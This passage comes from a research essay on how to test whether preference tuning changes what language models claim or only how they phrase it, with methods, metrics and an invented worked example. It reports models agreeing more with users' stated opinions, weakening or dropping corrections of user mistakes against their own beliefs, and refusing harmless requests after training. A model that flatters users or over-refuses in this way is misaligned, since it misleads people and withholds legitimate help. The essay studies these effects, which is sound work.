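These judgements are subjective, and human annotators agreed only weakly with one another. But the automated judge matched their consensus better than the average annotator did, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the judgement of any single sentence.

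Belem and colleagues also told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the average share of altered paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. They also brought strengthening and weakening roughly into balance, so an average across many paraphrases could look unbiased even though two in five had changed.

The researchers found no meaningful relationship between a model's own position on a claim and whether its edit strengthened that claim. An edit can therefore misrepresent the writer without being dishonest in the sense used for an assistant's own claims, because the model is restating the writer's view.

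Belem and colleagues suggest that models may apply a genre's writing conventions regardless of how certain the source was. That could make a cautious finding firmer and a blunt opinion milder, which could explain why the findings were strengthened but the student essay was softened. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text directly.

These results also matter for studies that use a model to change tone, such as Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment, because a rewrite can keep every fact in an answer and still make the answer sound more or less certain.

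### Missing dates and references

An edit can also remove the evidence for a claim. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, improve 3,000 passages from language-technology papers published in 2022. They based their ten prompts, including "Please polish the following text", on ones their colleagues and students used.

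The edited passages had longer words, a less varied vocabulary and more adverbial clauses. They also contained fewer dates, which Miletić and Falk attribute to the model's tendency to remove references. Miletić and Falk do not report how many passages lost a date.

In a scientific paper, a reference is part of the content. Suppose an author writes, "Accuracy falls on long sentences (Lee, 2019)", and the model deletes the citation. The claim about accuracy is the same, but readers can no longer see that the finding is Lee's or where to check it.

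Readers may not object to such edits. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 of the original passages with their edited versions. They tended to find the edited versions clearer and more exciting, with no reliable difference in how much they trusted the two. If people who rate preference data respond the same way, they will reward the smoother text even when the edit has removed a source, unless they compare it with the original.

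### Whether preference tuning is responsible

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that RLHF may encourage models to write whatever most people find convincing. These editing studies tested only fully trained assistants, not base models, so they cannot show whether preference tuning causes the changes.

Some errors could arise without any preference tuning, because a model usually generates the whole text again instead of correcting individual words as a human editor can. If the model has a 98% chance of preserving each claim, independently of the others, it has only a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of preserving every claim in an essay that makes 30.

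Random copying errors would not explain a consistent tendency, such as strengthening cautious findings more often than weakening them. Preference tuning could contribute to that, as could instruction tuning or conventions learned in pretraining. Giving the same editing tasks to one model before and after preference tuning would help separate these explanations.

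## How to measure register and content separately in paired outputs

The most direct way to find out what preference tuning changes is to give one model the same prompts before and after tuning and compare the answers. A complete study would measure register, claims, commitment and belief in the same answers, which none of the studies described so far did. Public checkpoints and measuring tools for such a study exist, but the tools make errors. Some would make a change in style look like a change in content, and others would hide a real change in content.

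### Choosing the checkpoints

The main comparison should be between an instruction-tuned checkpoint and the checkpoint that developers trained from it by preference tuning. Answers from the base model and the finished assistant would show how large the effect of that stage is beside the rest of the training. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten open models through their stages in this way to see how far each imitated its users' dialect. These are some of the candidates:

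| Model | Public checkpoints, in order | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Base (Llama 3.1), instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR | Meta has not released the base model's training data |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR | These models are weaker than current ones |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Instruction tuning started from a reasoning model, not from the base model |
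| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment | The "before" checkpoint for DPO is the one after reinforcement learning |
| Instella-MoE | Base, instruction tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | There is only one size |

*Welcome to Open Instruct*, a page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), lists the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 checkpoints by stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similarly complete release. The suite in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) is newer but not more useful, since it consists of five base models.

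Checkpoint names can mislead researchers who are choosing a baseline. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven models, notes that InternLM2's developers trained its assistant from InternLM2-Base. They also released a model called simply InternLM2, which had additional pretraining. Using that model as the baseline would mix the effect of the extra pretraining with the effect of tuning.

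The preference data differ too. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one, and added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 65% to 80%, so a claim that changed during DPO may reflect better reasoning rather than a rater's taste. The data for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 came more from AI judges' rankings of answers from many models, which is closer to ordinary preference tuning.

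To study human preferences, researchers could run DPO themselves on human judgements, starting from a public instruction-tuned checkpoint. Kou and colleagues did a similar run with the smallest OLMo 2 model, though with dialect pairs. Repeating the run with the "preferred" answer in each pair picked at random would show how much of any change comes from further training alone.

### Prompts and samples

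Four groups of 100 prompts would cover the areas where earlier studies found changes: factual questions with known answers, messages in which the user makes a mistake, requests for advice, and questions on which informed people disagree. Each checkpoint would answer every prompt six times with the same sampling settings. Kou and colleagues also drew six answers per prompt, at a temperature of 0.7.

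Pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stated opinion are especially useful. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested every public training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B with such prompts. Training after the base stage made all three models agree more with a stated opinion. The largest increase was at the DPO stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect of stating an opinion grew from 19 to 42 points. This is direct evidence that preference tuning can change content, although a measure of agreement can't show whether the model had information that contradicted the opinion.

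A base model needs a prompt that makes it respond as an assistant, and the choice of prompt can determine the result. Kou and colleagues tried the bare request, the tuned model's own chat format, and a transcript that begins by describing a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. They scored how much the replies imitated a user's informal style, where 0 means not at all and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.41 with the chat format but 0.02 in the main results, apparently with a different format. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.04. Instruction tuning therefore seems either to remove nearly all of this imitation or to add a little, depending on the base model's prompt.

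Comparing the instruction-tuned and DPO checkpoints avoids the problem because both use the same chat format. For comparisons with the base model, researchers should also run the tuned checkpoints on the transcript.

The limit on reply length also needs to be set carefully. Kou and colleagues' limit of 400 tokens cut off 67% to 79% of replies from tuned models. Raising it to 1,024 tokens barely affected their dialect scores, but in a study of claims, any claims lost to the cutoff would look like claims the model had left out.

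### Measuring register and politeness

Researchers can measure register by counting Biber's grammatical features in each answer. They should leave hedges, boosters and modal verbs such as "may" out of this count because those belong to the measure of commitment. Otherwise, if a model's answers only became less certain, their register would seem to have changed too.

Politeness classifiers have the same problem. The best-known training set, the Stanford Politeness Corpus, contains about 11,000 requests by Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues introduced it in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013). Five people in the United States rated the politeness of each request on a slider. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the most polite quarter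 of requests from the least polite quarter.

| Training and test data | Classifier's accuracy | People's accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia for both | 84% | 87% |
| Stack Exchange for both | 78% | 81% |
| Trained on Wikipedia, tested on Stack Exchange | 68% | 81% |
| Trained on Stack Exchange, tested on Wikipedia | 75% | 87% |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy would probably fall further on assistants' answers, because every request in the corpus has two sentences and ends in a question mark. The test also omits the middle half of the requests, where politeness is hardest to judge. All five raters agreed on which side of neutral a request fell for only 3% to 8% of those requests.

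Many of the classifier's cues also express how certain the writer is. Requests with hedges scored 0.14 above average for politeness, those with "could you" or "would you" scored 0.47 above, and those with phrases such as "in fact" scored 0.38 below. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.7. A model that expressed less certainty in its claims could therefore score as more polite without adding any courtesy.

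ConvoKit, a free toolkit for analysing conversations, marks each politeness strategy separately, so researchers can keep thanks, greetings and apologies in the register score and leave out the cues that express certainty. They should also report positive and negative politeness separately, because an overall score could miss a switch from one to the other. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* found that models often hedge or minimise imposition where people would build rapport.

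A language model can also classify politeness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested one on remarks from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. It chose the same politeness strategy as human readers for 91% of the remarks on which those readers agreed. On another dataset, of feedback on performances such as recitals, it was only 70% accurate. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but just 1 of 14 hints.

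Li and colleagues think the difference arose because the human annotators knew the speaker's real opinion. "It was interesting" is a hint only if the speaker disliked the recital. An automated judge may therefore miss replies in which politeness has replaced a claim, so people should compare a sample of replies with the earlier checkpoint's answers.

### Extracting and matching claims

Claim extraction turns an answer into a list of short statements. FActScore, a method from 2023, divides a text into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that a reference source supports. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three such facts: where she was born, what she did and what she won.

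*Stick to What You Know* (2026) used FActScore to compare stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The DPO checkpoint made more supported claims than the instruction-tuned one but also refused more often. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of supported claims. These results suggest that later training improved factual reliability, but they do not show whether the model kept its original claims, because replacing ten true facts with ten other true facts would leave the score unchanged.

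Claimify, a method that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, handles ambiguity more carefully. It selects sentences with checkable content, uses context to work out references such as "it" or "next year", and skips sentences whose meaning remains unclear. It was designed for fact-checking, so it omits opinions and recommendations. A study of preference tuning needs those too, because "you should tell her" may be the main point of an answer to a request for advice. The extractor must also keep each hedge with its claim. If it turns "could perhaps weigh about 4,900 N" into "weighs about 4,900 N", the comparison will miss a change in how confidently the model states the claim.

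Researchers can match the claims with an entailment model, which classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They test each claim from the instruction-tuned model's answer against the whole DPO answer. A claim counts as kept if the DPO answer implies it, reversed if the DPO answer contradicts it, and dropped otherwise. Testing each claim from the DPO answer against the whole instruction-tuned answer identifies the claims that the DPO model added.

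A test that checks only for contradictions would count omissions as agreement. For example, the water-tank reply that left out the error does not contradict anything in the plain correction.

Entailment models tend to rely on shared vocabulary, so they may miss a reversal that keeps nearly all the same words. Researchers should first test the model on pairs that differ only in a number, a name or the word "not", and on pairs that make the same claim in different registers, then check a few hundred matches from each checkpoint by hand. Errors may largely cancel out if their rate is the same at both checkpoints, but if the rate is higher for warm or heavily formatted answers, they could create a false difference between the checkpoints.

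### Measuring commitment

FactBank, a 2009 corpus of news reports, is one source of training and test data for commitment. Its annotators labelled events as certain, probable or possible, and recorded whether each event was said to have happened or not. They labelled the writer's view separately from the views of people the writer mentions. In "The minister said the bridge was safe", the minister is committed to the claim but the journalist is not. Similarly, when a model's output changes from "X is true" to "some experts say X", it no longer commits to X, and a list of hedges would miss that change.

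The CommitmentBank (2019) covers harder cases. It contains 1,200 passages in which a clause falls within a question, a negation, a condition or the scope of a word such as "might". Readers rated how committed the writer was to the truth of the clause, from −3 to 3. "She didn't realise the bridge was closed" suggests that it was closed, while "She didn't think the bridge was closed" does not indicate whether it was. Both sentences are negated, so the difference comes from the verb.

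Neither corpus contains assistants' answers, and neither shows whether a hedge expresses doubt or tact. They are better for finding a classifier's weaknesses than for proving that it will work on an assistant.

Word lists are simpler but less precise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* uses this score:

net stance = 100 × (confidence words − uncertainty words) / total words

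Suppose an answer's certainty score is the number of confident words minus the number of hedges, per 100 words. A 200-word answer with one "clearly" and four uses of "perhaps" scores −1.5. If tuning adds 200 words of plain explanation, the score rises to −0.75, although the original claims are no firmer. Negation rules can handle "not clearly" and stop "no doubt" from counting as a sign of doubt, but they don't correct for this dilution.

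Comparing commitment one claim at a time is safer. For each matched claim, a judge would rate whether each version presents it as possible (1), probable (2) or certain (3). A plain statement should count as certain, because readers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment relied on plain answers almost as often as on boosted ones. Researchers should report how many claims became weaker and how many became stronger, since an average can hide changes in opposite directions.

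### The outcome measures

The table defines the main outcomes. "Before" means the instruction-tuned checkpoint and "after" means the DPO checkpoint.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Register distance | √(average of z² over all features), where z is a feature's change in average rate divided by its standard deviation among the "before" answers |
| Claims kept, dropped or contradicted | Three shares of the "before" claims, which add up to 100% |
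| Claims added | Share of the "after" claims that the "before" answer neither implies nor contradicts |
| Change of commitment | Shares of kept claims that become weaker or stronger, with the average change on the three-point scale |
| Belief mismatch | Share of testable claims that contradict the same checkpoint's consistent answers to neutral questions |

If three register features change by 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations, the distance is √((1 + 4 + 4)/3), or about 1.7. To measure belief mismatch, researchers could ask each neutral question ten times, each in a new conversation, and treat an answer as a belief only if the model gives it at least eight times. They must do this at both checkpoints, because preference tuning may have changed the neutral answers as well as the claim.

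### The noise floor

Two answers from the same model also differ, so the study needs to measure the noise floor, which is the amount of disagreement that sampling produces by itself. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits to the dilemmas changed 7.5% of verdicts, mostly within that range, while retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed 24.3%. Li and colleagues found that 14.2% of votes changed when they replayed their games with the same wording, and their model can vary its answers even at temperature 0.

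Each checkpoint needs its own noise floor because tuning changes how varied the answers are. *Beyond Surface Alignment* found that instruction tuning narrowed the spread of stories from OLMo 2 7B by 42% and DPO narrowed it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 15% and 26%. A suitable comparison uses both floors:

excess disagreement = (agreement within "before" + agreement within "after") / 2 − agreement between "before" and "after"

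In the earlier example, tuning raised the chance of answering "yes" from 30% to 76%. Two "before" answers agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, and two "after" answers agree 64% of the time, for an average of 61%. One of each agrees 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 40% of the time, so the excess disagreement is 61 − 40 = 21 points.

For a yes-or-no claim, this excess equals the square of the change in probability, here 0.46². A change of 10 percentage points would produce an excess of only 1 point, which a study could easily miss. For important claims, researchers should also compare how often each checkpoint makes them.

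### Putting both answers into one register

Judges and extractors may treat a warm answer differently from a plain one even if both make the same claims. As a control, another language model can rewrite both answers in the same plain register before extraction. If most of the apparent change in claims disappears, the extractor was probably responding to style. Rewriting only the DPO answers would be a poor control because the rewriter's mistakes would then affect only one side of the comparison.

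However, the rewriter may change the meaning. Li and colleagues told theirs to preserve certainty, evidence and sentiment, and checked its output automatically. Two researchers then examined 49 rewrites the system had accepted.

| Requested style | Both researchers recognised the style | Both thought the meaning was intact |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 100% | 70% |
| Positive politeness | 92% | 85% |
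| Negative politeness | 77% | 92% |
| Hint | 69% | 8% |
| All rewrites | 84% | 63% |

The two researchers agreed about meaning only slightly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement), because one reported far more losses of meaning. The 63% is therefore a strict and uncertain estimate. The figure for hints is low because hints leave the claim unstated, which makes them unsuitable as "same content" versions of direct statements.

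The automatic checks had looked much better in an earlier test. A stricter version, used when varying vocabulary and sentence structure, correctly classified about 98% or more of both the faulty and the sound rewrites in a set built by the researchers. Planted errors may be easier to catch than a rewriter's own mistakes, so such a test cannot replace human checking.

A study should extract claims from both the original and the rewritten answers and look for results that appear in both. It should measure commitment only in the originals, since Belem and colleagues found that even with careful instructions, two in five paraphrases were either more or less certain than their sources. It should also use different models to rewrite and to judge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* separated these roles because a model may favour its own writing.

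Two further tests can check the whole procedure. In one, people rewrite some instruction-tuned answers in the DPO model's style without changing any claims, and the procedure should detect a change in register only. In the other, they change one claim in each answer and leave the style alone, and the procedure should detect a change in content only.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the instruction-tuned answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 50 correct a mistake by the user, each in a different conversation. The main results are:

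| Outcome | Two instruction-tuned answers | Two DPO answers | Instruction-tuned against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register distance | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Claims kept | 84% | 88% | 81% |
| Claims dropped | 15% | 11% | 16% |
| Claims contradicted | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Kept claims that became weaker | 4% | 3% | 6% |

Register changed by 14 times its noise floor. The share of claims kept is only 5 percentage points below the average of the two floors, and only 6% of the kept claims became weaker. A reader might conclude from these totals that preference tuning changed almost nothing but style.

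Separating the corrections from the other claims gives a different result:

| Claims before DPO | Kept with the same or greater commitment | Kept but weaker | Dropped | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 corrections | 16 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 950 other claims | 745 | 25 | 154 | 26 |
| **All 1,000 claims** | **761** | **49** | **160** | **30** |

Of the corrections, 32% keep their full strength, compared with 78% of the other claims. Suppose that 84% of the corrections would keep their full strength between two instruction-tuned answers. With 50 corrections, the margin of error around 32% is about 13 percentage points, which is too small to explain the drop from 84%.

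If all the weakened claims went from certain to possible, the average commitment of the kept claims fell by 49 × 2 / 810, or about 0.12 on the three-point scale. Among the 40 corrections that the model kept, which are the claims users most need, it fell by 24 × 2 / 40 = 1.2, about ten times the overall drop.

Neutral questions, which contain no user mistake, can help explain the weaker corrections. Suppose the DPO model consistently answers the neutral question correctly in 20 of the 24 cases where it hedged. Those 20 hedges then reflect tact or evasion, and the other 4 may reflect doubt. Suppose it also answers correctly in 3 of the 4 cases where it approved the user's mistake. Those 3 approvals contradict its own neutral answers, which suggests that preference tuning has affected honesty as well as content.

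When estimating uncertainty, researchers should resample whole prompts rather than individual claims, because claims from the same answer are related. They should also decide in advance which outcomes matter most. Li and colleagues found that changing vocabulary and sentence structure altered about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for 15 comparisons.

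### Length, refusals and ability

A longer answer adds new claims and is also more likely to repeat any given claim from the earlier answer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the average answer from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model shrank from 367 to 253 tokens after reinforcement learning and then grew to 495 after DPO. If we compare answers from before and after DPO, the model could appear to have kept most of its claims simply because it wrote almost twice as much.

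Fixed-length samples, like the 50-word stretches that Ming and colleagues used, work for measuring register but can cut a claim off partway. To measure claims, researchers should add a condition in which every checkpoint answers in one sentence. *The Alignment Paradox* kept Tülu 3's answers to about three tokens at every stage, so length cannot explain its finding that confident errors rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after instruction tuning.

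Refusals should stay in the results as a separate category, because dropping them would hide a change in content. During the later stages of training, the Apertus models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Preference tuning can also change a model's claims by making the model more capable, as the mathematics gains at Olmo 3's DPO stage suggest. Reporting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and separately how many changed from right to wrong, would help distinguish such gains from the effects of rewarding agreement or confidence.

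### Testing the training update directly

A further test avoids extractors and judges. Kou and colleagues wrote pairs of replies with the same content but different dialect features, then measured how much each training stage raised or lowered the probability of each reply. The same method can test tone and claims with four replies to a user's mistake. For each reply y to a prompt x, researchers would calculate

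update(y) = [log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)] / number of tokens in y

A positive value means that preference tuning made the reply more probable. Here are some invented results:

| | Corrects the mistake | Approves the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Cool | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Tuning favoured warm replies over cool ones by 0.16 per token, whether the replies approved or corrected. It also favoured approving replies over correcting ones by 0.04 in both tones. The second result would be evidence that training rewarded agreement itself, rather than increasing it only as a side effect of warmth.

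The four replies should be similar in length, and the analysis should adjust for how probable each was before tuning. Kou and colleagues found that their result for OLMo 2 32B changed sign after they adjusted for length and initial probability. That model's DPO stage had strongly boosted replies that were previously unlikely. The method shows only how training changed the probabilities of chosen replies, so it cannot replace a study of the answers users would receive.

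### Which results would settle the question

Evidence for the "style only" view would have to show a register distance well above its noise floor, with claims, commitment and belief mismatch close to theirs. Researchers should define "close" before collecting the answers, for example as within 2 percentage points for each share. The whole confidence interval would have to fall within that margin for every group of prompts, including prompts that contain a user's mistake. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough to show that the content measures stayed close to their noise floors.

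A clear rise in contradictions, lost corrections or weakened claims after preference tuning, even in just one group of prompts, would refute the claim that tuning changes only style. The evidence would be strongest if the rise appeared in at least two model families, remained after the rewriting control, and people reading the original answers confirmed it. If belief mismatch also rose, tuning would have made the model less honest.

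Other results would support only narrower conclusions. If the DPO model kept every earlier claim at the same strength but added new ones, tuning would have changed how much it says without reversing its positions. If the content changed during instruction tuning and then stayed the same through DPO, "style only" would describe preference tuning in that model, but not its training as a whole.
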